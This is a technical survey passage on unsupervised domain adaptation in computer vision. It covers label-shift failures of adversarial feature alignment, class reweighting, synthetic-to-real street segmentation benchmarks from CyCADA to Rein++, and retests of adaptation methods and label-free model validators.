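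They tested this with MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. All target images still resembled labelled source images, so ordinary source training should have been enough. But the domain-adversarial network became steadily less accurate as they removed more digits. The counting argument explains why. If 0, 1 and 2 are missing from the target, perfect alignment and zero source error imply that about 30% of target images get one of those three labels, all wrongly. When the target was MNIST-M, which has photographic backgrounds, adaptation helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than source-only training.

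Johansson and colleagues then froze the adapted features and trained a new label predictor on target labels. This predictor was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on target labels. The features therefore still contained enough information to recognise the digits, and the errors came from applying the source predictor to them.

In other cases the features do lose information that the target needs. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with images that consist of two numbers, where the label is 1 if the second number is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. If a feature extractor keeps only one number, either choice gives perfectly matched features and allows zero source error, since a negative first number also indicates label 1 in the source. But a predictor that learns this rule is wrong on every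 target image. Keeping the second number would allow a perfect solution, but no method can tell which number to keep from source labels and unlabelled target images.

Their alternative upper bound on the target error has three parts:

- the source error, with more weight on features that are common in the target;
- a penalty for target features that are rare or absent in the source;
- the extra target error that arises because the features discard information.

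The first two can be estimated from the available data, but estimating the third requires target labels. The third is zero if the original image can be recovered from its features. However, an extractor that preserves everything also preserves the differences between the domains, so it cannot increase their overlap. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest also requiring the network to reconstruct the image approximately, which discourages it from discarding too much.

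### Matching within classes

One reply to these objections is to match features class by class. CDAN does this by using the network's predictions in place of the missing target labels. If each class has the same feature distribution in both domains, a label predictor has the same error rate on that class in both. CDAN assumes that most of the predictions are right and that each class is about as common in one domain as in the other.

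Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared CDAN with DANN. On the standard datasets, where classes are fairly balanced, CDAN was ahead by 2.6 points on transfers between MNIST and USPS, 3.7 on VisDA and 4.5 on Office. They then created label shift by keeping only 30% of the source images in half of the classes. CDAN stayed ahead of DANN, but its digit accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.2%. The source-only model lost only 1.5 points, so having fewer training images explains little of CDAN's drop.

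CDAN would also fail to detect the error in the one-dimensional example. The source point −0.8 and the target point 1.2 both have the feature 0.2, so a predictor with zero source error assigns both to class 0. The domain classifier then receives the same feature and predicted class from both domains, so it provides no signal for correcting the error. A developer would need the target point's label to learn that it belongs to the other class.

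### Reweighting the source classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed a way to keep alignment while allowing class frequencies to differ. Their assumption, generalised label shift, is that there are features Z whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains:

p_S(Z | y) = p_T(Z | y) for every class y

Ordinary label shift assumes that the images in each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is unrealistic for a transfer from renderings to photographs. Generalised label shift assumes this only of the features. If it holds, the joint error, which is the sum of the source and target errors, is at most twice the highest error rate on any source class. A network that misclassifies at most 5% of each source class would have a joint error of at most 10%, whatever the class frequencies in the target.

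To align such features, each source class needs a weight w_y, its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The target frequencies are unknown, but the network's own mistakes on source images make it possible to estimate them. Suppose the source is half positive and the network is right on 90% of each class. If it predicts "positive" for 82% of target images, the weights must satisfy

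0.45 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.82
0.05 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.18

The numbers on the left are the shares of source images with each combination of prediction and true class. The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, so the target is 1.8 × 50% = 90% positive. The calculation uses no target labels, but it is valid only if the network also classifies 90% of each class correctly in the target, which generalised label shift implies.

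The full algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and training:

1. Set all class weights to 1.
2. Train for one pass through the data, multiplying each source image's domain loss by the weight of its class. The label loss gives every class equal importance.
3. Record the predictions and solve the equations approximately, with no negative weights, because an exact solution is unstable when data are limited.
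4. Average the new weights with the old ones and return to step 2.

When the source is 50% positive and the target is 90% positive, correct weights make the source effectively 90% positive for the domain classifier, so perfect alignment no longer forces any errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights to DANN and CDAN and tested them on the datasets with reduced source classes. They also tested versions with the true weights, which a developer would not have.

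| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 75.7% | 49.0% | 75.7% | 51.3% |
| DANN | 83.2% | 52.9% | 76.2% | 51.8% |
| DANN, estimated weights | 92.5% | 60.2% | 82.6% | 57.6% |
| DANN, true weights | 94.5% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 60.9% |
| CDAN | 88.2% | 60.2% | 81.6% | 56.3% |
| CDAN, estimated weights | 93.2% | 65.8% | 83.9% | 61.2% |
| CDAN, true weights | 94.8% | 66.9% | 85.5% | 63.7% |

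On Office and Office-Home, unweighted DANN was barely better than no adaptation. On the original datasets, whose classes are fairly balanced, the estimated weights added only 1.2 to 2.7 points to DANN and 0.1 to 1.1 to CDAN. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also created 100 transfer tasks between MNIST and USPS with random class frequencies. Weighted DANN beat unweighted DANN on all of them, by 6.6 points on average, and the gain grew with the difference in class frequencies.

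A further test links the gain more directly to the lower bound. Using true weights only in the label loss raised DANN's accuracy on the reduced digit data from 83.2% to 84.5%, while using them only in the domain loss raised it to 94.4%. Ordinary DANN also became less accurate after a few passes through these data, while the weighted version kept improving. This supports the claim that matching unequal classes causes the late decline better than the original digit experiment did.

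Each accuracy is the highest its network reached on the target test set at any point in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to methods whose accuracy drops as training continues, but a developer without target labels could not tell when accuracy had peaked.

Estimating the weights can also reproduce an existing mistake. Suppose ordinary alignment has already finished in the 50% and 90% case, so that the network predicts "positive" for half of the target images. With zero source error, solving the equations gives a weight of 1 for both classes, which would be correct only if the class frequencies were the same in both domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that whenever the source error is zero and the weighted features match, the estimate reproduces the current weights, whether or not they are correct. Their algorithm must therefore find good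 weights before alignment is complete. In the one-dimensional example, every target prediction is wrong even though the estimated weights, 1 and 1, are correct.

A hospital's records may show roughly how common a diagnosis is, and a developer could use that frequency instead of an estimate. But the records would not show whether each class has the same features in both domains, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues state that nothing guarantees this at any point in training.

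Later theory changes the assumption but still relies on one. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) questions whether the data determine a unique answer when a method learns the features and the class weights together. It instead assumes ordinary label shift across several source domains, but allows a fraction of them to violate that assumption arbitrarily. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the appearance of each class change within limits set by a chosen family of functions.

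### Classes with low accuracy after adaptation

Average accuracy can hide classes that a network rarely recognises. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution* that CDAN averaged 68.0% on Office-Home but only 20.3% on the five worst of its 65 classes. A method built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, averaged 74.5%, and 32.8% on its five worst classes. The paper gives no such figures for a source-only model, so it does not show how much of the imbalance comes from adaptation.

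Their remedy, VILL, counts how often the network predicts each class on target images. It gives rarely predicted classes more weight in the source label loss and adds a second loss that pushes the network to predict them more often in the target. Together, the two changes raised CDAN's accuracy on the five worst classes to 26.8%, with an average of 67.9% over all classes. The second loss alone raised accuracy on the five worst classes to 26.0%.

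VILL and the weighting method of Tachet des Combes and colleagues can make opposite adjustments from the same predictions. If a network rarely predicts "stapler" in the target domain, their method may estimate that staplers are rare there and reduce the weight of source staplers. VILL increases that weight, on the assumption that the network is missing staplers that are present. Results on Office-Home cannot show which adjustment is safer in a new domain. A developer would need some target labels to find out whether the staplers are absent or misclassified.

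## From a video game to real streets: adapting images, outputs and labels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or traffic light, to every pixel of an image. Labelling one street photograph this way takes a person more than an hour, while labelling a frame from a computer game can take seconds. Since 2016, a standard test of adaptation has therefore been to train a network on labelled frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V and then have it segment photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset of real streets, mostly in Germany.

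### The two datasets and the score

For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) filmed 50 cities from a moving car between spring and autumn, avoiding heavy rain and snow. They labelled 5,000 images in detail and divided them into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with no city in more than one group. Labelling and checking took over 1.5 hours per image. When two people labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. Adaptation studies use the training images without their labels and usually report results on the 500 validation images.

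The game frames come from Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, who had no access to the game's code. They used the commands that a game sends to the graphics hardware instead. These commands specify meshes (the shapes of objects), textures (the pictures on their surfaces) and shaders (small programs that compute how a surface looks). Richter and colleagues recorded the commands for every 40th frame and processed them in four steps:

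1. Compute a fingerprint from the content of each mesh, texture and shader, so that software can recognise the same item in other frames and after a restart of the game.
2. Draw each frame a second time, with colours that encode which mesh, texture and shader produced each pixel.
3. Group neighbouring pixels with the same combination into patches. A combination almost always belongs to a single type of object, so nobody has to trace outlines.
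4. Let a person click on a patch and choose its class. The software copies this label to every patch with the same combination in all frames. It also learns rules, for example that anything drawn with a certain mesh is a car.

This produced 24,966 frames with labels for 98.3% of their pixels. The labelling took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per frame. All but 333 frames were already at least 90% labelled when the annotator reached them.

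Richter and colleagues used the game frames to supplement real labels. On CamVid, a smaller set of street images, adding the frames raised the segmentation score from 65.0% to 68.9%. With the frames and only a third of the real labels, the score was 65.2%. Adaptation is harder because the network receives no real labels.

The score is the mean intersection over union, or mean IoU. For one class, it is

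IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, FP those it wrongly assigns to it, and FN those it misses. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 bicycle pixels, and a network finds 600 of them but also marks 200 other pixels as bicycle. The IoU is 600 / (600 + 200 + 400) = 50%. The mean over 19 classes gives bicycles the same importance as roads, which cover a far larger area. One early network trained only on the game labelled 54% of Cityscapes pixels correctly but had a mean IoU of 17.9%, because it scored zero on riders, trains, motorbikes and bicycles. For comparison, Cordts and colleagues got about 10% by giving every image the same label map, with the most frequent class at each position.

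### CyCADA: translating the training images

*CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) used that early network as a baseline. Its method translates each game frame into the style of the real photographs and trains the segmentation network on the translated frames, using the game's original labels. The full method has five parts.

1. **Source model.** A network f learns the task from labelled source images.
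2. **Translation.** A generator G turns source images into images in the target style, and a discriminator D learns to distinguish them from real target images. As in other generative adversarial networks, D tries to raise the following quantity and G tries to lower it, where x_s is a source image and x_t a target image:

   mean log D(x_t) + mean log(1 − D(G(x_s)))

3. **Cycle consistency.** The translation loss alone would allow G to ignore its input and draw any convincing street. A second generator, F, therefore translates from target to source, and both generators pay a penalty if a round trip changes the image:

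   mean |F(G(x_s)) − x_s| + mean |G(F(x_t)) − x_t|

4. **Label check.** The source model, now frozen, classifies each image before and after translation. The generators pay a penalty if its answer changes.
5. **Feature alignment.** A new network trains on the translated images, while a domain classifier pushes its features for translated and real images together.

Tests on digits show why the fourth part is necessary. When Hoffman and colleagues translated house numbers from SVHN into the style of MNIST without the label check, a digit could become a convincing MNIST digit of a different class and then turn back into the original house number. Cycle consistency does not rule this out, because if G turns every 3 into an 8 and every 8 into a 3, and F reverses the swap, every image still returns to its original. The translated digits as a group also look like MNIST, so the match is as misleading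 as in Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example.

The label check is limited by its source model, which classifies only 67.1% of MNIST digits correctly. Even with the check, some digits changed class when cycle consistency was left out. On this transfer, translation alone raised accuracy only to 70.3%, and adding feature alignment raised it to 90.4%. Between MNIST and USPS, which look more alike, translation alone reached about 96% in both directions and feature alignment added almost nothing.

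### How translation changes a street scene

For street images, Hoffman and colleagues left out the label check because the generators, discriminators and segmentation network did not fit into memory together. They trained the remaining parts in stages, first translation, then segmentation, then feature alignment. The street results therefore come from a version without the label check, which had prevented wrong labels on digits.

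Most of the visible changes were harmless. The game's colours became less vivid, and its rough, blemished roads became smooth like those in Cityscapes. But the generator also tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the frame. The label map did not change, so those pixels kept the class of whatever the game had drawn there. Hoffman and colleagues think the ornament is probably irrelevant to segmentation. In another test, they translated autumn scenes into winter scenes within SYNTHIA, a synthetic dataset. The generator put snow on the pavements but not on the roads, although SYNTHIA's own winter images had snow on both. A network trained on the translated images could learn to treat snow as a sign of pavement.

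The ornament is an example of a more general problem. The discriminator compares two collections of images, so the generator can lower its loss by adding whatever is more common in the target. If trees fill the upper part of most target photographs but of few game frames, painting trees over the game's sky would make the collections more similar, but the label map would still mark those pixels as sky. Cycle consistency would not prevent this if the second generator learned to remove the trees. The conflict between alignment and unequal class frequencies described in the previous section therefore also occurs when aligning pixels.

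Translation still improved segmentation considerably. With DRN-26, the better of the two networks that Hoffman and colleagues tried, the source-only model had a mean IoU of 21.7%. Feature alignment alone raised it to 31.7%, translation alone to 37.0%, and both together to 39.5%. The same network trained on Cityscapes labels scored 67.4%, so the two methods together made up about 39% of the difference. Adding feature alignment to translation raised the IoU for roads from 63.7% to 79.1% but lowered it for bicycles from 28.7% to 20.4%.

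Translated images have a practical advantage over aligned features because developers can look at them. When there are no target labels, inspecting the images is one of the few ways to notice that adaptation has gone badly wrong, although convincing images do not guarantee better segmentation.

### AdaptSegNet: aligning the predicted label maps

*Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (Tsai, Hung and colleagues, 2018) aligns the network's outputs instead of altering the images. A game frame and a photograph may differ in colour, texture and lighting, but their correct label maps usually share a layout, with road at the bottom, sky at the top and cars on the road.

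Their method, AdaptSegNet, works as follows. The segmentation network gives each pixel 19 class probabilities. A domain classifier receives the resulting map and estimates, at each position, the probability that the map belongs to a source image. The segmentation network trains on

L = L_seg(source) + λ L_adv(target)

where L_seg is the usual label loss and L_adv is the sum of −log D over all positions in a target map, with D the estimated probability of "source". The network can lower this loss by producing target maps that look more like source maps. This is the same kind of loss as in ADDA, applied to outputs instead of features.

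Outputs are easier to align than features, partly because features have many more dimensions and describe appearance as well as content. A domain classifier can therefore easily find some difference between the domains in their features, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that it then provides a poor signal for matching them. They tested both approaches on a ResNet-101 at four values of λ between 0.0005 and 0.004. Output alignment scored between 40.1% and 41.4% at every value. Feature alignment scored 39.3% at its best value but between 32.8% and 35.9% at the other three, below the source-only model's 36.6%. A developer with no target labels could not have identified the best value, so output alignment's low sensitivity to λ may matter more than its 2-point lead in best score.

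A second domain classifier, attached to predictions from an earlier layer, raised the score to 42.4%. Most of the improvement came from large classes. The IoU for cars rose from 49.9% to 73.7% and for pavements from 16.8% to 36.0%. It fell for poles, traffic signs, trains and bicycles. Tsai and colleagues explain that small objects such as poles and signs merge easily with the background. Unequal class frequencies may explain why the IoU for bicycles fell from 36.0% to 28.1%. Hoffman and colleagues note that bicycles and trains are poorly represented in the game. A network that learns to imitate the game's label maps may therefore learn to predict few of them.

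In an appendix, Tsai and colleagues raised the score to 44.1% with a different adversarial loss. They also replaced the game with Synscapes, a more photorealistic synthetic dataset. Without any adaptation, the model trained on Synscapes scored 45.3%, slightly higher than the best adapted model trained on the game. Adaptation raised the Synscapes score to 53.1%.

### ADVENT: aligning uncertainty

A source-only network tends to be confident on game frames and uncertain on real photographs. *ADVENT* (2018) uses this difference. It measures uncertainty at each pixel by the entropy of the class probabilities p,

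H = −Σ p log p

With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and equal probabilities give the maximum of 0.69. One version of the method adds the entropy of target predictions to the training loss, so that the network learns to produce more confident predictions, but it treats each pixel separately. The other version takes the layout of the scene into account by giving a domain classifier the map of entropy values and training the segmentation network to make target maps look like source maps.

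*Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) still uses this transfer as a benchmark, and lists ADVENT at 45.5% against 37.1% for a source-only model. However, a low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a pavement as road, its entropy there is already low, so neither version trains it to correct the label.

### Self-training with a slowly changing teacher

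Self-training teaches the network to predict a specific pseudo-label for each target pixel, whereas an adversarial loss only rewards maps that look plausible overall. Because the network produces the pseudo-labels itself, it can reinforce its own mistakes. *DAFormer* (2021) combined several ways to limit this risk with a newer kind of network, and it scored far higher than the adversarial methods.

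The method keeps two copies of the network. The student trains normally. The teacher produces the pseudo-labels, and its weights are a running average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← a θ_teacher + (1 − a) θ_student

If a is 0.999, each training step moves the teacher only 0.1% of the way towards the student. A single bad batch therefore hardly affects the pseudo-labels. One training step looks like this:

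1. The student trains on a game frame with its true labels.
2. The teacher labels a real photograph and assigns each pixel its most probable class.
3. The method calculates a confidence weight, the share of pixels whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold. If the teacher is that confident about 70% of the photograph, the weight is 0.7.
4. The method selects some of the classes in the game frame, for example cars and traffic signs, and pastes their pixels onto the photograph. The label map of the mixed image combines true labels for the pasted pixels with pseudo-labels for the rest.
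5. The student trains on the mixed image. Pasted pixels count fully, and pseudo-labelled pixels count according to the confidence weight.
6. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

With mixed images, the student always trains on some correct labels next to real scenery, even if the pseudo-labels are poor. But a wrong pseudo-label that the teacher assigns with high confidence still counts almost as much as a true label.

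A student network trained on few images of bicycles will rarely predict one, and its teacher will then produce few bicycle pseudo-labels. Rare-class sampling breaks this cycle by choosing source images in two steps. It first picks a class, favouring those with few pixels in the game, and then picks a frame that contains it. *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2023) describes two further measures that preserve what the network learned from ImageNet photographs. Training starts with very small steps, and a penalty keeps the features of countable objects, such as cars and people, close to their original values.

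Earlier methods mostly used convolutional networks, which build features by combining neighbouring pixels over many layers. DAFormer instead uses a transformer, in which the features for each part of the image can directly include information from distant parts.

Two successors change how the model uses context. HRDA combines a small high-resolution crop, which preserves details such as distant poles, with a larger low-resolution crop, which shows the surroundings. MIC hides random patches of a target photograph and trains the student to predict the labels the teacher gave the complete image. To label a hidden piece of pavement, the student has to use the road and buildings around it.

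### Scores from 2017 to 2025

The table gives the mean IoU on Cityscapes for networks trained on the game, without and with unlabelled Cityscapes images. The backbone is the part of the network that computes features.

| Method | Year | Backbone | Without target images | With target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyCADA | 2017 | VGG-16 | 17.9% | 35.4% |
| CyCADA | 2017 | DRN-26 | 21.7% | 39.5% |
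| AdaptSegNet | 2018 | VGG-16 | not given | 35.0% |
| AdaptSegNet | 2018 | ResNet-101 | 36.6% | 42.4% |
| ADVENT | 2018 | ResNet-101 | 37.1% | 45.5% |
| DAFormer | 2021 | SegFormer transformer | 52.3% | 68.3% |
| HRDA | 2022 | SegFormer transformer | 57.4% | 73.8% |
| MIC | 2023 | SegFormer transformer | not given | 75.9% |
| Rein++ | 2025 | CLIP-Large | 62.4% | 72.0% |
| Rein++ | 2025 | DINOv2-Large | 70.7% | 76.9% |
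| Rein++ | 2025 | Radio-Giant | 71.9% | 78.2% |

The figures from DAFormer onwards come from *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, *Rein++* lists AdaptSegNet at 47.8%, 5.4 points above the score in AdaptSegNet's own paper, and does not state the backbone. The number of unlabelled images also varies. Hoffman and colleagues used 19,998 Cityscapes images for CyCADA, while Tsai and colleagues used 2,975.

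### Separating the network from the method

Much of the progress in the last column comes from better networks. Tsai and colleagues found that an unadapted ResNet-101 scored 36.6%, while their adapted VGG-16 scored 35.0%. The unadapted ResNet-101 also beat CyCADA with VGG-16, which had gained 17.5 points from adaptation. They therefore argued that adaptation methods need testing on strong baselines.

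Similarly, DAFormer leads ADVENT by 22.8 points with target images and by 15.2 points without them, so about two thirds of its advantage does not depend on adaptation to Cityscapes. Without target images, DAFormer scores 52.3%, which is higher than the adapted scores of all the older methods in the table. This lead comes partly from the transformer, but rare-class sampling and the protection of ImageNet features also help when there are no target images.

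The remaining third reflects a better use of target images. These images added 16.0 points to DAFormer and 16.4 to HRDA, which use self-training, but only 8.4 to ADVENT and 5.8 to AdaptSegNet, which use adversarial alignment. The self-training methods gained more even though they started from a higher baseline, where improvement is usually harder.

Wei and colleagues tested individual parts of Rein++, which reuses much of this self-training recipe, by removing them. With a DINOv2-Large backbone, the complete method scored 76.9%. The score fell to 71.6% without mixed images and to 74.4% without masked images. Removing the mixed images lowered the score for trucks most, from 89.6% to 54.9%.

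### Large pretrained models, with and without target images

By 2025, many researchers had replaced networks pretrained on ImageNet with vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on far more images. CLIP was trained on captioned images, DINOv2 on images alone, and Radio to imitate several other foundation models. Wei and colleagues tested how well such models transfer from the game to Cityscapes.

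Their simplest test froze the backbone and trained only a segmentation head on game frames. DINOv2-Large scored 68.1%, almost the same as what DAFormer scored using target images. The other frozen models ranged from 54.8% for CLIP-Large to 69.0% for DINOv2-Giant. InternVL, with 6 billion parameters, scored 63.9%, so size alone did not determine the result.

Training the whole backbone on the game lowered DINOv2-Large's score to 65.7% and DINOv2-Giant's to 64.6%. Wei and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting and the loss of knowledge from pretraining. But full training raised the scores of CLIP, EVA02 and Radio, so freezing the backbone is not always better.

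Rein++ is a compromise between the two. It freezes the backbone and adds a small trainable module after each layer. The module compares a set of learned vectors with the features f of each image patch and uses the similarities to calculate a correction Δf. The next layer then receives f + Δf. For DINOv2-Large, this requires about 3 million trainable parameters in the backbone instead of 304 million, and it raises the score without target images from 68.1% to 70.7%. Wei and colleagues list a similar score, 71.8%, for SoMA, also from 2025. *Causal-Tune* (2025) also works without target images and uses the same default combination of a DINOv2 backbone and a Mask2Former segmentation head.

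When target images are available, Rein++ continues with self-training, using an averaged teacher, rare-class sampling, mixed images and masked images. It also uses outlines from SAM 2, a model that separates objects without naming their classes. A small module learns to assign classes to these outlines and helps train the student, but the finished network does not need SAM 2.

Target images still helped every foundation model, but less than they had helped earlier networks. They added 9.6 points to CLIP-Large, 6.2 to DINOv2-Large and 5.1 to DINOv2-Giant, compared with about 16 to DAFormer and HRDA. The best adapted score, 78.2% with Radio-Giant, is 2.3 points above MIC, though MIC's backbone is far smaller than Radio-Giant, which has more than a billion parameters. Another method from 2025 in the same comparison scored 76.8%, nearly the same as Rein++ with DINOv2-Large.

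More varied synthetic data was at least as useful as target images. Wei and colleagues added two other synthetic street datasets, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn, to the game frames. DINOv2-Large then scored about 78.5% without target images, compared with 76.9% after training on the game and adapting to Cityscapes. DINOv2-Giant reached 79.0%, more than any model that had adapted from the game alone. A developer who can render more varied scenes may not need photographs from the target domain, at least for clear daytime streets. But only the segmentation training is known to have been free of target images, and the pretraining collections are so large that they may well contain similar street photographs.

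Some weak classes are not visible in the averages. With DINOv2-Large, the IoU for pavements was 63.4%, against 80.1% for MIC and 70.7% for DAFormer, although Wei and colleagues describe their results on simple categories such as road and pavement as comparable to those of other methods. Adaptation had raised the pavement IoU only slightly, from 61.9% without target images. When they trained the whole backbone during adaptation instead of using the small modules, the IoU for bicycles fell from 65.7% to 0.3%. The mean fell by only 5.4 points, of which bicycles account for 3.4.

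The settings may also favour Cityscapes. Wei and colleagues tested five sizes for the compressed form of the learned vectors and chose 16, which gave the highest score of the five on Cityscapes (70.7%) but the lowest on BDD100K, a more diverse driving dataset (61.1%). A size of 32 gave the same average over Cityscapes, BDD100K and a third real dataset, with a Cityscapes score 1.5 points lower and a BDD100K score 2.7 points higher. The 1.5-point difference on Cityscapes is larger than the gap between many of the recent methods.

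## Adaptation methods retested under equal tuning and on field data

Published gains from adaptation are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and baselines and often choose settings using target accuracy. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) tested many methods with the same network and amount of tuning, then measured how well a developer could choose among the resulting models without target labels.

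The study first reviewed 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. For each transfer task, it calculated how far each paper's best method was ahead of DANN, the network trained against a domain classifier with gradient reversal, and averaged these leads by year. On Office-Home, the largest average lead on any task grew from 4.0 points in 2017 to 20.3 in 2021. On Office, it grew from 1.2 to 15.7 points. But few papers had reimplemented DANN, so newer methods may have been compared with old results from a poorly tuned DANN.

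### The same tuning for every method

Musgrave and colleagues retested algorithms from 20 papers on 19 transfer tasks: MNIST to MNIST-M, six between the Office domains and twelve between the Office-Home domains. On Office and Office-Home, all methods used a ResNet-50 and started from the same source-only model. For each method and task, they tried 100 random settings, trained four more networks with the best setting and averaged the results. They repeated the search with features from a second layer of the network. They used target labels to choose the best settings, as did most of the papers they reviewed, so the accuracies show what each method can achieve with ideal tuning.

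| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| ADDA | 84.9% | 76.2% | 59.7% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| MCD | 94.3% | 84.3% | 61.9% |
| Minimum entropy | 56.4% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| MCC | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| MCC with DANN | 94.3% | 88.7% | 69.6% |

Minimum entropy trains the network to make confident predictions on target images. MCC (minimum class confusion) penalises predictions that split their probability between classes.

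DANN did much better in the retest than its reputation suggests. In the 2017 CDAN paper, the entropy-weighted version of CDAN led DANN by 5.5 points on Office and 8.2 on Office-Home. In the retest, CDAN was 1.4 points behind DANN on Office and 0.3 ahead on Office-Home. The 20.3-point lead over DANN was on the transfer from product pictures to art, where the best of the 29 methods and combinations in the retest led DANN by 3.5 points (64.2% to 60.7%). The largest lead over DANN on any Office-Home task in the retest was 7.9 points.

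The source-only model was also a stronger baseline than papers had suggested. Seven of the 29 entries, including ADDA and MCD, had a lower average accuracy than the source-only model on Office-Home. Results on digits predicted results on objects poorly. MCD was among the best methods on MNIST-M but lowered accuracy on Office-Home, while MCC did the reverse.

These accuracies are lower than usual for Office, partly because Musgrave and colleagues held back a fifth of the images in each domain and tested on unseen target images. They also used the same optimiser and batch size throughout, and one learning rate for all parts of a network. They acknowledge that some methods may need other settings to perform at their best, so ADDA's low score does not prove that separate encoders are a bad idea.

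### Choosing a model without target labels

A developer has to choose a method, its settings and when to stop training. Each training run produces many checkpoints (saved copies of the network at different stages), and their accuracy on target images can differ widely. A developer with labelled target images could measure each checkpoint's accuracy and keep the best. Musgrave and colleagues point out that anyone who has such labels should train on them instead.

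Unsupervised adaptation needs a validator, a score that ranks models without target labels, but papers rarely used one. Of the 49 papers, 35 had official code, which used all the target labels to choose models in 30 cases and relied partly on target labels in three more. Only 11 of these papers named their method for choosing models, and only two of those named the one in their code. Six papers reported using one of three label-free validators, but the code for five of them used target labels, and the code for the sixth used the entropy of the predictions.

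Musgrave and colleagues tested three validators that use no target labels. The simplest is information maximisation (IM). Let p_i be the class probabilities for target image i, N the number of target images and H the entropy. The score is

IM = H(mean of all p_i) − mean of all H(p_i)

A network scores high when its predictions are confident for each image but spread evenly across the classes overall. With two classes, a network that confidently assigns half of the images to each class scores 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, the maximum. If it confidently assigns every image to the first class, both terms are 0, so the score is 0. If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image, the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. But a network that assigns half of the images to each class and gets every one wrong also scores 0.69, because the formula does not use the correct labels. The network in Zhao and colleagues'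 one-dimensional example, which mislabels every target point, could therefore get a perfect score.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) scores a model using labeled source images held out from training. A domain classifier estimates how much each image resembles the target domain, and DEV gives more weight to the model's errors on the most similar images. It then applies a correction that divides by the variance of these weights. If the domain classifier gives all the images nearly the same weight, the variance is close to zero and the score can become enormous. This is a problem for validating adapted models because adaptation tries to make the domains indistinguishable.

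Soft neighbourhood density (SND) measures whether each target image has many close neighbours in feature space, on the theory that good features form dense groups. SND fails when the network puts all target images in a single group, which gives a high score despite very low accuracy.

### The accuracy lost with real validators

For this test, Musgrave and colleagues recorded the validator score, source accuracy and target accuracy of models throughout training. They collected 1.36 million such records on 11 of the 19 tasks. They then used each validator to choose one model per task from all methods, settings and checkpoints. The table gives averages over the six Office transfers. The second column shows the result after removing every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's.

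| Validator | All models | After removing models with low source accuracy | Best available model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 77.7% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| DEV | 3.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| SND | 3.2% | 3.2% | 89.7% |
| SND, lowest score wins | 41.6% | 72.0% | 89.7% |

An accuracy of 3.2% is one in 31, which is what a network gets by assigning every image to the same one of the 31 classes. SND selected such networks even among models that passed the filter, so they still recognised source images well. Across all the records, SND tended to be higher for less accurate models, so Musgrave and colleagues also tested it in reverse.

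Even the best validator in the table lost about 12 points compared with choosing by target labels, while the best combination in the retest beat DANN by only 2 points on Office. The models chosen by IM were also less accurate on average than the source-only model in the main retest, which scored 81.3%, although that figure comes from held-out target images and the validator results come from target training images. A developer who used IM to choose among all these models might have done better not to adapt at all. The filter greatly improved DEV's results, but Musgrave and colleagues had set its 98% threshold by looking at the models with the highest target accuracy, so it also relied on target labels.

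It was easier to choose only the settings and checkpoint for a method fixed in advance. When DEV was used to choose them, MCC lost 3.3 points on average and DANN lost 5.5. The losses varied considerably between tasks, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points for DANN, so a developer could not safely expect the average loss in a new domain.

### Better validators and a larger test

A follow-up by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared 35 versions of eight validators on a million checkpoints. The checkpoints came from ten methods on 31 tasks, including 12 new transfers between real photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches from the DomainNet collection.

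ClassAMI was the most successful of their new validators. It uses a standard algorithm to cluster the images by their features alone, then measures how well the clusters match the classes that the network predicts. The score is high if, for example, the images predicted to be mugs form one cluster and those predicted to be staplers form another, rather than both being scattered over the same clusters.

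The best pairing was MCC with ClassAMI, which averaged 68.6% on the object datasets, 2.3 points below MCC's average when checkpoints were chosen with target labels. For DANN, none of the label-free scores ranked checkpoints better on average than accuracy on held-out source images, and selecting by that accuracy gave a result 5.4 points below selection with target labels. MCC's lead over DANN therefore grew from about 3.3 points with target labels to 6.4 points when each method used its best validator. The usual comparisons miss this practical advantage of methods whose good models are easy to recognise.

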